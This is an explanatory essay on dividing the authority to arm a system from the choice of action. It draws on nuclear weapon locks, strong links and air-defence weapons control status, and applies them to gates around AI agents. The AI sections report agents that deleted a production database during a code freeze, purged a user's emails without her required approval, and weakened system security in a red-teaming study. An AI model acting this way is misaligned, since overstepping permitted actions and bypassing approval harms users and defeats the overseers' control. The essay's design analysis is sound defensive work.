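# Separating the authority to arm from the choice of action, in weapons and AI agents

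## What does it mean to separate arming from choosing the action?

Some systems can do enough harm that their designers divide control between two parties. One party chooses what the system will do, such as which target a missile flies to or which command a computer runs next. The other controls whether the system can carry out that choice. Many nuclear weapons have a coded lock, called a permissive action link, that keeps them from arming until someone enters the right code. Air defence crews work under a weapons control status, an order that sets which classes of aircraft or missile they may engage. Engineers now build comparable controls around AI agents, programs in which a language model pursues a goal by acting on a computer (running commands, editing files, sending messages) without a person directing each step.

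Suppose an agent is asked to free disk space on a company's server. It lists the largest files, finds an old backup and issues a command to delete it. The command fails because the agent's credentials let it list and read files but not delete them. An administrator, working from a separate account, must enable deletion before the agent can delete anything.

Agents sometimes make harmful choices during harmless tasks. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a program that rewords harmless instructions until an agent does damage its user never wanted. In one case, an agent asked to set up a single account with restricted remote access switched on password logins for the whole system, which left every account easier to attack. In one set of tasks, the program produced harm from up to 72.5% of the starting scenarios with the model Claude 4.5 Haiku,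 but because it searches for failures, that rate doesn't show how often agents fail in everyday use. Such failures also happen outside the laboratory. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) lists, among other incidents, a Replit coding agent that deleted a production database during a code freeze.

Three things have to happen before the backup is gone. Selecting is choosing the action, in this case to delete this particular file. Arming puts the system into a state where the chosen action can take effect. Here, the administrator does this by switching on the right to delete. Release is the final step that makes the action happen, which here is running the delete command. The agent is the action selector, and it also performs the release once the administrator has armed the system. The control that blocks the command until then is a gate, and the right to open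 it is arming authority.

Military usage divides the sequence into more steps. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013), a directive still in force with later amendments, defines pre-arming, arming and launching separately. Pre-arming configures the weapon so that the later steps can start the sequence leading to a detonation, arming readies the firing system to respond to the fuze, and launching sends the missile into flight. The directive calls for measures to prevent each of these steps from happening by accident, and to prevent anyone from taking them deliberately without orders.

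One party can hold all three powers, or they can be divided. An agent that runs with an administrator's full credentials has all three. If it only lists files to delete, and a person then unlocks and deletes them, the agent has only selection. If a person chooses the file and grants the agent a one-time right to delete it, the agent has only the release.

In US nuclear forces, the President has sole authority to use the weapons, and so both chooses the action and authorizes it. Missile crews launch the missiles, but they cannot do so without a code from outside. As Lewis and Tertrais (2019) write in *Pressing the Button*, "Authority is not the same thing as ability." The code keeps a crew that has the ability from acting without the authority, but it does not check the President. In *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, Davis (2019) proposes that first use require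 the assent of someone independent, such as the Secretary of Defense or congressional leaders. This would add a second safeguard between the President's choice and the authorization.

Arming can also be a separate step without being assigned to a separate person. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, recounts how the weapons officer on the Hiroshima mission practised fitting the bomb's gunpowder primer so that he could install it after takeoff. Heavily loaded bombers had been crashing on the runway, and he feared that a crash with the primer in place would wipe out the island. His plan made arming a separate, later step, but a member of the crew still carried it out. It therefore guarded against an accident but not against misuse by the crew.

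The administrator in the disk example doesn't have to know more about the files than the agent does. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, treats permission as a separate reason to ask, which can apply even when the agent knows every relevant fact. The agent may be right that the backup is obsolete, but the decision to delete it can still belong to someone else.

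### Two keys, and a lock that starts shut

Computer science has called this separation of privilege since 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed it among eight principles for controlling access to stored information. The principle is that, where feasible, a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust and flexible than one that needs only one. The paper credits this observation to the computer scientist Roger Needham. Once the mechanism is locked, its owner can give the keys to different programs, organizations or people, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust will open it. The paper's examples are a bank safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people each give the correct command.

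In the disk case, which is a special form of the principle, the agent chooses the deletion and the administrator decides whether it can take effect. They do different jobs, whereas two officers who each turn a key do the same job.

Another of the eight principles, fail-safe defaults, explains how a gate differs from a stop button. A gate blocks by default, so the backup survives unless the administrator acts, whereas a stop button permits by default, so the backup is deleted unless somebody notices in time and presses it. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to keep out people who should get in, which is soon noticed, while a mistake in one that identifies what to forbid tends to let things through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. A stop button also works only if the harm is slow enough to interrupt, and deleting a file can take less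 than a second.

### One action or a whole mode

An administrator can give per-action approval, which covers one specified action, such as deleting a particular file once. The administrator can instead give mode authorization, which covers a class of actions over a period, such as deleting anything in the temporary folder until six o'clock. A weapons control status is a mode authorization, and so is the setting a user chooses to let an AI agent edit files without asking each time.

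Per-action approval requires someone to be available to review every request. With mode authorization, the approver decides only once, but has to judge a whole class of actions before knowing which of them will come up.

The largest mode authorization on record may be the one President Eisenhower gave the US armed forces in 1957, which allowed them to use nuclear weapons in set circumstances when there was clearly no time for a specific decision by the President. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers argue that such pre-delegation keeps the arsenal usable after an attack that kills the leadership or cuts its communications, keeps legal authority with elected civilians, and costs almost nothing. They also describe a risk. Because pre-delegation exists for moments when nobody higher up can answer, it rules out any coded lock that depends on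 a higher authority. A commander who holds it must have everything needed to give a valid order, and can therefore make an unauthorized order look valid to everyone further down the chain. While the mode lasts, and inside its limits, the commander's integrity is the only safeguard.

### Four properties of a gate

Any gate can be judged by four properties:

- its holder is independent of the action selector;
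- authorization travels by a channel that the selector cannot write to;
- the system stays in a safe state when no authorization arrives;
- each authorization has a limited scope and duration.

Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* describes a commercial example of this separation, which protects backups in the company's cloud. A backup administrator runs the vault that stores the backups, and a security administrator owns a separate object, the Resource Guard. To delete backup data that the guard protects, the backup administrator must request a temporary role on the guard, which the security administrator grants or withholds. The cloud software checks for the role when the deletion request comes in and rejects the request if the role is missing.

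The holder's independence is a matter of degree. Microsoft ranks arrangements by how separate the guard and the vault are. The weakest puts both in the same subscription (one billing and administrative unit), and the strongest puts them in different tenants (separate organizational directories with their own accounts). In every arrangement, the backup administrator must hold no standing role that could open the guard. Even with separate accounts, though, the two judgements may not be independent. If one AI model chose the deletion and a second copy of the same model approved it, both copies could misread the file in the same way even if the access rules were satisfied. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault or mistaken belief defeats several safeguards at once.

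The channel that carries an approval matters because an agent that can write to it can approve itself. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, modern safety rules call for a switch inside the weapon that closes the firing path only on a unique pattern of pulses signalling human intent. The weapon cannot store that pattern, and a person has to enter it. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* describes an agent that purged the emails of a safety director at Meta, although she had told it to wait for her approval. By her account, the agent lost the instruction when it summarized its conversation history. Her rule existed only in text that the agent could rewrite, so it could not stop the agent from acting without her approval.

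A safe state is easy to define for backups, because if nothing happens, the data stays. The intent switch is similar, since any wrong pattern locks it in the safe position. In other systems, doing nothing can also cause harm. A server with a full disk may stop serving customers, and an air defence crew that holds its fire may lose what it was defending. For those systems, somebody has to decide in advance which failure counts as the safe one.

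Gates tend to weaken when the authority they grant is too broad or lasts too long. Microsoft tells the security administrator to revoke the temporary role after the approved work or after a set time. It also says to grant only the narrowest role that will do, because two broader roles also allow their holder to delete the guard. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder similarly wanted the system to check every access, and were sceptical of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed in the meantime.

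A gate can do well on all four counts and still leave other ways to cause the damage it is meant to prevent. Microsoft makes protection mandatory for two operations, removing the guard and switching off the vault's security features, but lets customers leave the deletion of backup data unguarded. The guard also covers only the stored backups, so an agent with the right credentials could still delete the live database they were copied from.

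### The always/never dilemma

The Department of Defense states that an American nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the President authorizes it, and must never detonate in any other environment or for any other reason. Insiders call this the always/never rule. Under the "never" half, the chance of a premature detonation before the weapon receives its enabling and arming signals must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per credible accident.

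The political scientist Peter Feaver called the two demands a dilemma because measures that serve one tend to hurt the other. Arceneaux (2023) gives an example of each in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*. Leaders who hand the ability to fire to lower commanders can respond faster, but fewer people can then stop a mistaken launch. Tight central control makes a mistaken launch less likely, but it slows the response, and an enemy may destroy the command before it can give the order. Scott Sagan concludes in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that the commands were "asked to do the impossible", in a passage reproduced in Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. The Department of Defense directive itself defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance.

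Changing how many key holders must agree to open a gate trades wrongful actions against wrongful refusals. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a key holder wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate requests and wrongly approves 2% of bad ones. If two such holders must agree, and they err independently, a bad request gets through only when both are wrong, which happens 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of the time. But a legitimate request fails if either one refuses, which happens 1 − 0.98 × 0.98 = 3.96% of the time. Compared with a single holder, wrongful actions fall fiftyfold and wrongful refusals nearly double. If either holder can open the gate alone, the rates are reversed, so 3.96% of bad requests get through and 0.04% of legitimate ones are refused.

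Better equipment can reduce both errors. A faster and more reliable channel gets more legitimate orders through without admitting any bad ones. But Feaver and Geers judge that communications able to survive every worst case would be prohibitively expensive, if they are possible at all. They add a third demand, civilian control much tighter than for conventional weapons, which can make the other two harder to reconcile.

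States can also move along the scale over time. Arceneaux sorts them by when they give lower commanders the ability to use the weapons: in peacetime, early in a crisis, or late in one. Delegating early in a crisis withholds that ability on ordinary days and grants it when it might be needed, but this is also when information is getting worse and misjudgement is more likely. An administrator who gives an agent broad deletion rights in the middle of an outage takes a similar risk.

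How strict a gate should be depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Wrongly refusing a deletion may mean an hour of trouble with a full disk, while wrongly permitting one may lose the only copy of a company's records. When the harms are that unequal, even a large rise in refusals is worth accepting for a small fall in bad deletions. Cold War planners considered wrongful refusal the worse error, because they feared that an arsenal slow to respond would invite attack. Davis argues that this ranking is out of date. If the response to a surprise nuclear strike could reasonably wait many hours, then pre-delegation and launching while enemy missiles are still in the air should be options only under high alert.

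## How do the locks on nuclear weapons work, and when were they left open?

In late 1960, members of the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured sites in Western Europe where the United States kept nuclear weapons for its NATO allies to use in a war. Harold Agnew, a senior scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, went with them. At one airbase he noticed German fighter-bombers loaded with American nuclear bombs, and a young American soldier on guard. Burr (2014), in *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*, relates Agnew's later recollection of their conversation. Agnew asked what the soldier would do if the German pilots ran out and prepared to take off without permission. The soldier was unsure, and Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs.

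Arms Control Wonk's *Greetings from Los Alamos* gives another version, in which the guard was eighteen and carried a carbine, and the inspectors saw similar scenes in Turkey. They judged control of the weapons "inadequate and possibly illegal". US law required American custody until fighting began, but the committee had long considered that custody fictional, according to a summary of its study at the National Security Archive. The aircraft did not need the guard's permission to leave, so he could stop them only by acting in time.

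A document summary reprinted as OpEd News' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* describes two Pentagon papers from July 1961. In one, the research official Marvin Stern proposed mechanical and electronic locks. In the other, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, found the custody and control of the weapons entirely satisfactory. After reading both, John Pender, a State Department official, felt that units in the field would use their weapons when and how they saw fit, without waiting for the President.

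President Kennedy settled the matter on 6 June 1962 with National Security Action Memorandum 160, or NSAM-160, which committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use them. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) includes both the order and the advice behind it, from Kennedy's science adviser Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner listed four things a lock might achieve, each technically harder than the one before:

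- stop a single psychotic individual;
- meet the legal and political requirements of US control;
- prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat;
- keep the weapons useless to a group or foreign power that seized them by force.

He thought existing safeguards already partly achieved the first. The last was not possible until engineers could make a weapon destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. Wiesner set out five programmes of increasing breadth, and Kennedy chose the broadest. It was estimated to cost $23.4 million, and installation was due to finish by August 1964.

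Wiesner also pointed out that any level of command could hold the number that opened the lock. If circumstances demanded, headquarters could give it to the American custodian stationed with the weapon, which would return readiness and control to what they had been before the lock. He meant this to reassure people who feared having a weapon they could not use. But if the number were kept beside the weapon, every weapon in Europe could have a working lock without any separation between the authority to arm it and the choice to use it.

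### What the code unlocks

Agnew had described a prototype in a January 1961 memo, which Steven Bellovin of Columbia University quotes in a survey of permissive action links. A small decoder would sit in a hard-to-reach part of the weapon, with a cable running to a connector that the crew could reach. The decoder would complete the arming circuits only after the right coded signal came through the connector.

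The code is a preset number that makes the weapon operable, and it is the same for every target. A pilot who received it for a mission against one target could therefore use the bomb against another. The crew learns its target separately, through war plans and orders. The political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes the enabling message, which carries the unlock code, from the authorization message, in which the national leadership orders the weapon's use. The codes the President carries belong with the authorization message, because they prove who he is and do not unlock any weapon.

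Unlocking a permissive action link, or PAL, therefore lets the crew arm the weapon but doesn't approve each action they take with it. Whoever sends the code is trusting the crew to attack what it was told to attack.

American PALs come in lettered categories. The table draws on the Columbia University survey and on a declassified US government list in the online collection The President and the Bomb. The list is undated, but it mentions the Department of Energy, so it was written in 1977 or later.

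| Type | Code | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 3 digits at first, later 4 or 5 | Blocks access to the arming parts or breaks a circuit; in some versions two people each know half the combination |
| Category A | 4 digits | Electromechanical switch for missile warheads; the crew plugs in a portable device to enter the code |
| Category B | 4 digits | For bombs; the crew can work it from the cockpit, check the code, change it or relock the weapon; later models limit the number of tries |
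| Category C | 6 digits | Too many wrong codes disable the bomb; possibly just a late form of Category B |
| Category D | 6 digits, with six valid unlock codes | One transmission can unlock a chosen group of weapons; other codes serve for training or disable the weapon |
| Category F | 12 digits | Otherwise similar to Category D |

The survey has no entry for a Category E. Its sources differ on small points, such as whether Category A took four digits or five.

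With several codes per lock, headquarters can send a group code that unlocks only the weapons it chooses. If every bomb in Europe shared one code, releasing it for a single squadron would disclose the code for all of them. A training code lets crews rehearse the whole procedure and get a realistic response from the lock without unlocking anything.

### Guessing and bypass

A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values. At ten seconds a try (an invented figure), a thief could go through all of them in about 28 hours. Six digits would take 116 days at the same rate, and twelve digits more than 300,000 years. Limiting the number of tries protects the weapon more than adding digits does. If a Category D lock allowed five guesses (also an invented figure) before disabling the weapon, and six of a million possible codes were valid, the thief's chance of success would be about 1 in 33,000, compared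 with 1 in 200,000 for a single valid code. Group codes therefore add flexibility but make guessing somewhat easier.

Designers worried more about someone bypassing the lock than guessing its code. A longer code does not stop someone who wires around the lock, as a car thief can do with an ignition. According to Dan Caldwell's 1987 history, quoted in the Columbia University survey, the first PALs were simply attached to the weapon's circuitry, and designers recognized how easily someone could wire around them. They then buried the lock deep inside the weapon, and one designer compared bypassing a PAL to "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end". An intruder would have to take the weapon apart to reach the lock and then put it back together.

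Burying the lock only delays someone with skill and a workshop. In 1961, scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory stopped looking for an indestructible lock and began working on a weapon that would ruin itself if anyone tampered with it. By 1964 they had shown that this could work, and the government used the approach in weapons with Category D and F locks. Some designs wrap the weapon or its lock in a protective skin, and piercing the skin damages the weapon beyond repair. Wiesner had said that the fourth of his aims would need this kind of self-destruction.

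A mistake can also disable the weapon, which has to go back to the factory for reassembly after too many wrong codes or an attempted bypass. The protective barrier must also resist an enemy who tries to trigger the barrier on purpose to disable the arsenal. This is the always/never dilemma within a single component, because a barrier sensitive enough to catch every intruder might also disable weapons that their owners need.

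It is hard for outsiders to judge how well the later locks would hold, because the details are classified. Peter Stein and Peter Feaver wrote in 1987 that specialists believed even a thief with a full set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not set off a weapon with one of these locks without the code. *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a Department of Defense manual, makes the more modest claim that PALs in general delay deliberate unauthorized acts. That delay can give guards and soldiers time to reach the weapon and recover it.

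### Locks on the bomber and the missile

A PAL is inside the warhead or bomb. Strategic bombers and long-range missiles also have coded locks in the systems that carry the weapons, which the manual names separately. The Code Enable System requires a code before the pre-arming circuits on bombers and cruise missiles will work. The Positive Enable System requires a code before an intercontinental ballistic missile can launch. Writers often call all of these locks PALs, and the declassified list also calls PALs "coded switches", so the terms alone do not show where a lock is.

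A lock's location determines which threat it covers. A lock in a missile's launch system can stop the crew from firing, but it stays behind if someone removes the warhead, while a lock in the warhead goes with it.

The two kinds of lock can work in sequence. According to the Columbia University survey, when B-1 bombers stood on alert, ground staff unlocked the PALs in their weapons before takeoff, but the crew still could not use the weapons until they received a further authorization code. Crews of some other aircraft could operate the PAL from the cockpit, but the B-1 lacked this feature, apparently to save money. Once a B-1 was in the air, the outer lock was therefore the only coded lock that still kept the crew from using the weapons.

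Enabling and launching are also separate steps on Minuteman III missiles. An officer quoted by Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the missiles, compares enabling to cocking a single-action pistol. The crews must then turn their keys to launch.

### The unique signal

A PAL is meant to defeat people. Fires, crashes and short circuits are a different problem, and American weapons have separate devices for it.

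On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber lost a wing over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two nuclear bombs fell out as it broke up. One bomb's parachute opened, and the other bomb broke apart on the ground. Neither produced a nuclear explosion, but *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) points out that the fall exposed them to much the same conditions as a real attack. A sensor that arms a bomb when it detects a fall from an aircraft responds the same way whether or not anybody meant to drop it.

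Engineers had also relied on guesses about what accidents do to wiring. Plummer and Greenwood's *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* describes 1950s safety switches that ran on the aircraft's ordinary 28-volt supply. Analysts assumed that an accident would itself disable the weapon, because a fire would melt the solder and break the circuit, and a short circuit to ground would leave the weapon dead. They built elaborate probability models on these assumptions, but later tests showed that burned cables and circuit boards behave unpredictably and can pass current to places where it should not go.

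From the early 1970s, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, developed the "unique signal", which an accident would be very unlikely to produce. It unlocks a strong link, a rugged mechanical switch that otherwise keeps electrical energy away from the parts that cause a detonation. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Mueller, Spray and Cooper, 1992) compares the switch's operation to a maze with a choice between two directions at every step.

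The signal is usually a sequence of 24 events, each of type A or type B. On an electrical line, for instance, A might be a short pulse and B a long one. Steel teeth inside the strong link represent the correct order. Each correct event moves the mechanism forward one position. A wrong event at any position locks it in the safe state, and no later input can move it forward or reset it. The switch closes only after 24 correct events in a row.

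The unique signal is a safety device that protects against accidents such as a fire or a damaged power supply. Secrecy doesn't help with that, so the pattern is usually unclassified. Weapons also need a PAL for security, because a thief could look up a published pattern.

The equipment that carries the signal from the input device to the strong link must not store the pattern. If a computer along the way stored all 24 events, one fault could send them out in the right order, and an accidental match would be as likely as that fault, however long the pattern was. For the same reason, the channel handles one event at a time without accumulating them. Because the pattern isn't stored along the way, only the input device and the strong link have to respond to a crash in a predictably safe way. Engineers do not have to predict how every cable and circuit board in an aircraft would behave.

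A person therefore has to supply the pattern, but Sandia's engineers concluded that people could not reliably type 24 binary digits. Hexadecimal digits would shorten the typing to six keystrokes, but the engineers considered them unsafe, presumably because each keystroke would send four events at once. They suggested that the operator insert an object carrying the pattern, such as a memory key or a bar code.

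### The odds of an accidental match

If a damaged circuit produced A and B at random with equal probability, it would match the first event with probability 1/2, the first two with probability 1/4, and all 24 with probability 2^-24, or about 1 in 17 million.

This figure is meaningful because the mechanism locks up after a single wrong event. If it reset itself instead, a fault that ran through ten complete sequences a second would make 864,000 attempts in a day and have about a 5% chance of opening the switch. Some older devices did allow a reset, and according to the Columbia University survey, these used 47 events instead of 24. Each random attempt at 47 events has about a 1 in 140 trillion chance of matching.

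Faults in real accidents are not random, however, because the layout of a circuit board, the order of wires in a cable and the choice of materials make some faults more likely than others. A damaged power supply might send the same pulse repeatedly, and a loose contact might switch on and off at a regular rate. Mueller and colleagues call these tendencies "unknown and unknowable", since finding them all would mean analysing and testing nearly every part of the weapon system, and repeating the work after each modification.

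Their answer was to choose patterns for which a tendency of this sort makes a match less likely. The goal was that pure randomness should be the worst case. A simplified calculation shows how this can work. Take a pattern with twelve As and twelve Bs, and a faulty source that produces A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, each event independent of the others. The chance of a match is

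p^12 × (1 − p)^12.

This probability is largest when p is 1/2, where it equals 2^-24. If the source produces A nine times in ten, the probability falls to 0.09^12, or about 1 in 3.5 trillion. If the engineers had chosen a pattern of 24 As, the same source would match it with probability 0.9^24, or about 8%.

A good pattern must have equal numbers of A and B, and it must also mix changes and repetitions in an irregular order. If the pattern were ABABAB and so on, a source that alternates regularly would match it.

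### Two strong links and a weak one

A weapon usually has two strong links in series, and both must close before it can arm. The physicist Sidney Drell, whom the Columbia University survey quotes, explained the arithmetic. Tests and analysis gave confidence that a single strong link would fail to isolate the warhead in an accident less than once in a thousand times. The safety requirement was one in a million per accident, so the designers used two independent links:

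1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

One link opens the path to detonation when it receives the operator's signal, and the other when it receives an input that corresponds to the right flight path. At Goldsboro the fall resembled a real delivery. In an accident like that, the flight-path link might open the path as designed, leaving only the operator's link to prevent detonation.

The multiplication is valid only if the links fail independently. Suppose each still fails once in a thousand accidents, but one in ten of those failures (an invented figure) has a cause that defeats both, such as a fire hot enough to melt them together. Both then fail in about 1 accident in 10,000, a hundred times the permitted rate. To avoid such common-cause failures, designers give the two links different mechanisms and different patterns. They would also like to separate the routes by which energy passes through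 each link, but Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that the weapon does not always have enough space.

Because no barrier survives every fire, designers include a weak link, a part that the weapon cannot work without and that fails early. It is often the capacitor that stores energy for the detonators, built from materials that melt at a fairly low temperature. In a jet-fuel fire, the capacitor should fail permanently before the strong links do, after which the weapon cannot work even if the strong links fail. This only works if both parts are exposed to the same heat. In the first generation of strong links, the capacitor was not always close by, so a local hot spot could have damaged the strong link first.

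American weapons were involved in 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a full or partial nuclear detonation. Most of the best-known accidents happened in the 1960s, before these devices existed, so the record is not evidence that the unique signal works. The unique signal was also introduced slowly. In 1974 the Sandia engineers Glenn Fowler and Robert Peurifoy showed officials circuit boards burned in real accidents to convince them that the existing weapons were unsafe. A former colleague recalled in the film that Burr discusses that military officials thought there was already "enough safety". The briefing took years to affect the weapons in service. At the end of the 1990s the oldest weapons in the stockpile still had no unique-signal strong links, and engineers were struggling to find room for them.

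### How the holders weakened the locks

The armed forces had also resisted PALs. According to the Columbia University survey, they eventually came to support the locks because they could spread locked weapons out in a crisis and still keep control over their use. Spreading the weapons out made it harder for an enemy to destroy or capture them all.

In March 1963, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* put the programme to install locks on NATO weapons at the top of the government's priorities. Some locks were already in place by the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. But a record of a Pentagon official's conversation, held at the National Security Archive, shows that the Jupiter missiles in Turkey had none, even though Kennedy had directed that they should get locks first. During the crisis, on Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs told the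 American commander in Turkey to destroy the missiles if anyone tried to launch them without the President's permission.

The gaps lasted far beyond the planned completion date of 1964. Thomas Reed, a former Secretary of the Air Force, writes in his memoirs that when an armed dispute broke out between two NATO members in 1974, the US Secretary of Defense learned that many tactical weapons in the region had no PALs and that some of those countries' commanders wanted to get hold of the weapons. Reed does not name the countries, but the Columbia University survey takes them to be Greece and Turkey. According to the survey, PALs were not fully deployed until two years later.

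"Full" is a loose description, because about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had only mechanical locks in 1981. The declassified list of these weapons in The President and the Bomb includes nuclear artillery shells, demolition charges and the short-range missiles Honest John and Nike Hercules. Wiesner had recommended combination locks in 1962 for use until engineers could develop something better. Small weapons had less room for an electromechanical lock, but artillery shells and demolition charges were among the easiest weapons to carry off.

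The Navy mostly stayed outside the PAL system. Its officers could argue that a submarine at sea ran little risk of capture, carried no foreign crew and might be unable to receive a code when it needed one. PALs protected some naval weapons, such as nuclear depth charges, but only ashore. At sea, the Navy relied on keys and procedures that required most of a submarine's crew to take part in a launch. The exemption had reasonable grounds, but it meant that crews needed no outside code to launch their missiles until the Navy added a coded control to its missile submarines decades later.

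Delegating launch authority in advance also weakened the locks. President Eisenhower's 1957 authorization grew out of air defence. In 1955 a panel chaired by the scientist James Killian recommended nuclear warheads as the main armament against enemy bombers and urged the President to give the military "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads", according to the National Security Archive. On 19 January 1961, the day before Kennedy took office, Eisenhower and an aide showed him the book of existing advance authorizations (Burr 2020, *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*). Kennedy inherited this policy before he ordered the NATO locks.

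Advance delegation cannot work with a lock that only the President can open. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer and prominent researcher on nuclear command, wrote on Arms Control Wonk (2008) that military commands hold all the codes that authenticate launch orders and unlock the missiles. The commands keep these codes in many places so that an attack on a few headquarters cannot block a response. The Columbia University survey describes the PAL codes as fairly widely distributed, but not to the commanders of individual weapons.

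These arrangements still keep a missile crew from unlocking its missiles on its own, but they do much less to stop a senior command that holds both the unlock codes and the means to send a valid order.

### Were the Minuteman codes set to zero?

The best-known story about nuclear locks also comes from Blair, in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004). Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense under Kennedy and Johnson, believed he had arranged for locks to be installed on the Minuteman intercontinental missiles. Blair told him that the Strategic Air Command, which operated the missiles, had set the locks to eight zeros and that every crew knew it. McNamara replied, "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged." When Blair served in the early to mid-1970s, the launch checklist required crews to check that nobody had dialled in any digit other than zero. He attributed the setting to commanders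 who feared a delayed launch more than an unauthorized one.

The House Armed Services Committee asked the military whether this was true. The military replied that "a code consisting of eight zeroes has never been used" to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). The history blog Commonplace Facts (2020) reports that the military also described enabling a missile and then launching it as two separate processes, with codes that the launch centres do not store.

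Blair (2015) answered by citing a Minuteman technical manual. The June 1973 version instructs crews to keep the eight code wheels on the enable panel at 00000000 under normal conditions. According to Blair, its launch checklist includes a step for turning the enable switch but none for entering a code first. The March 1978 version adds the code-entry step. Blair also quotes the Strategic Air Command's history for 1977, which says the command had to end the launch centres' "independent launch capability" by "removing the launch enable code" from them. New panels would then enable the missiles only after the crew received an unlock code in the launch order.

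The manual proves that zeros were the normal setting of the wheels. The evidence that they stayed at zero during a launch is the missing checklist step and the memory of Blair, who says thousands of other former crew members could confirm it. The 1977 history is the strongest evidence, because it comes from the command itself and does not depend on which digits were used. If the command had to remove the enable code from the launch centres, the code had been there, and the crews did not need anyone outside to send it.

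The Air Force's denial is much narrower, rejecting only a code of eight zeros, and it may be literally correct. According to the passages Blair quotes from the 1973 manual, turning the switch makes a "secure code" available to the panel that transmits the enable command. The equipment may have stored a real code, and zeros on the wheels may have meant only that the crew had nothing to add. If so, the missiles required a proper code, but the crew could still supply it with one turn of a switch. The Air Force's statement does not show that crews needed a code from outside before 1977.

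Blair's account of motive has less support. Neither the manuals nor the quoted passage of the 1977 history shows that commanders chose zeros to defeat McNamara's safeguard. The decision to fit locks was also less settled than McNamara remembered, at least at first. In August 1963, the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed the decision until a feasibility report was ready.

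The reason for the change in 1977 is clearer. According to the command's history, the command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, and to make the longer duty bearable it would let one of the two officers in each launch centre sleep during a shift. With only one officer awake, it needed a lock that the officer could not open alone. In 2004 Blair had instead linked the change to his own warnings that terrorists might seize a launch centre.

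## What do weapons hold, tight and free control, and why were friendly aircraft still shot down?

A coded lock suits a weapon that may wait years for a single order. Air defence crews can have about a minute to decide what to do about an aircraft or missile that nobody expected, and they may have to decide many times in one night. Their commanders therefore give much of the permission in advance. They set a weapons control status, which tells the crews in an area what kinds of target they may fire at until the status changes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the US military's joint manual on air defence, defines three:

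- Under weapons hold, the most restrictive, crews may fire only in self-defence or when a proper higher authority orders them to.
- Under weapons tight, the normal status, they may fire only at targets identified as hostile.
- Under weapons free, the least restrictive, they may fire at any target not positively identified as friendly.

A newer edition of the manual came out in April 2023, according to the US Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*. The status is still in use. The US Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), an advisory paper, lists it as one of three tools air defence commanders use to manage a battle.

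The area air defence commander, who is responsible for defending the whole theatre, sets the status and can delegate that power to regional and sector commanders or lower. Several statuses can apply at once. A commander might declare weapons free around an important government site while the surrounding region is on hold, or set one status for aircraft and another for ballistic missiles.

The status is an order, not a lock like a permissive action link. US forces generally send it by voice or text chat rather than over their tactical data links. Crews keep the right to defend themselves under weapons hold, so the status cannot work by disabling their launchers. It restrains a crew only if they receive it and apply it correctly.

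### Who may label, prepare and fire

The weapons control status applies within the rules of engagement, the wider directives on when forces may start or continue fighting. Those rules define what counts as hostile, so two forces under weapons tight can have permission to shoot down different aircraft.

Identification authority is the right to label an unknown contact as friendly, hostile or something else. Senior commanders usually delegate it to the tactical level, and on some systems, including Patriot, a computer can assign the label automatically. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say automatic identification saves time in a crowded sky but warn that it can lead to attacks on friendly forces or civilians.

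Preparing to fire and firing also require separate permissions. An officer with commit authority can tell a unit to get ready, for example by sending a fighter to intercept an aircraft or having a missile battery track it. Firing requires engagement authority. Even when one unit holds both, the manual treats the decision to engage as separate. A commander may also delegate commit authority but keep engagement authority, so that a junior unit doesn't widen a conflict by accident.

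Fire control orders deal with particular targets as the battle changes. "Engage" directs or authorizes a unit to fire on a designated target, so it approves a single action, unlike a weapons control status. "Cease engagement" stops the firing sequence but lets missiles already in flight continue. "Hold fire" is an emergency order to stop firing and, if technically possible, to stop missiles in flight too. It is a different order from weapons hold.

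Air attack warnings are separate from the weapons control status. Commanders announce the likelihood of an attack as white, yellow or red, and a regional commander may raise the level for a region but not lower it. Commanders may reconsider the weapons control status when the warning level changes, but the change should not alter anything automatically, including anyone's permission to fire.

### The same aircraft under each status

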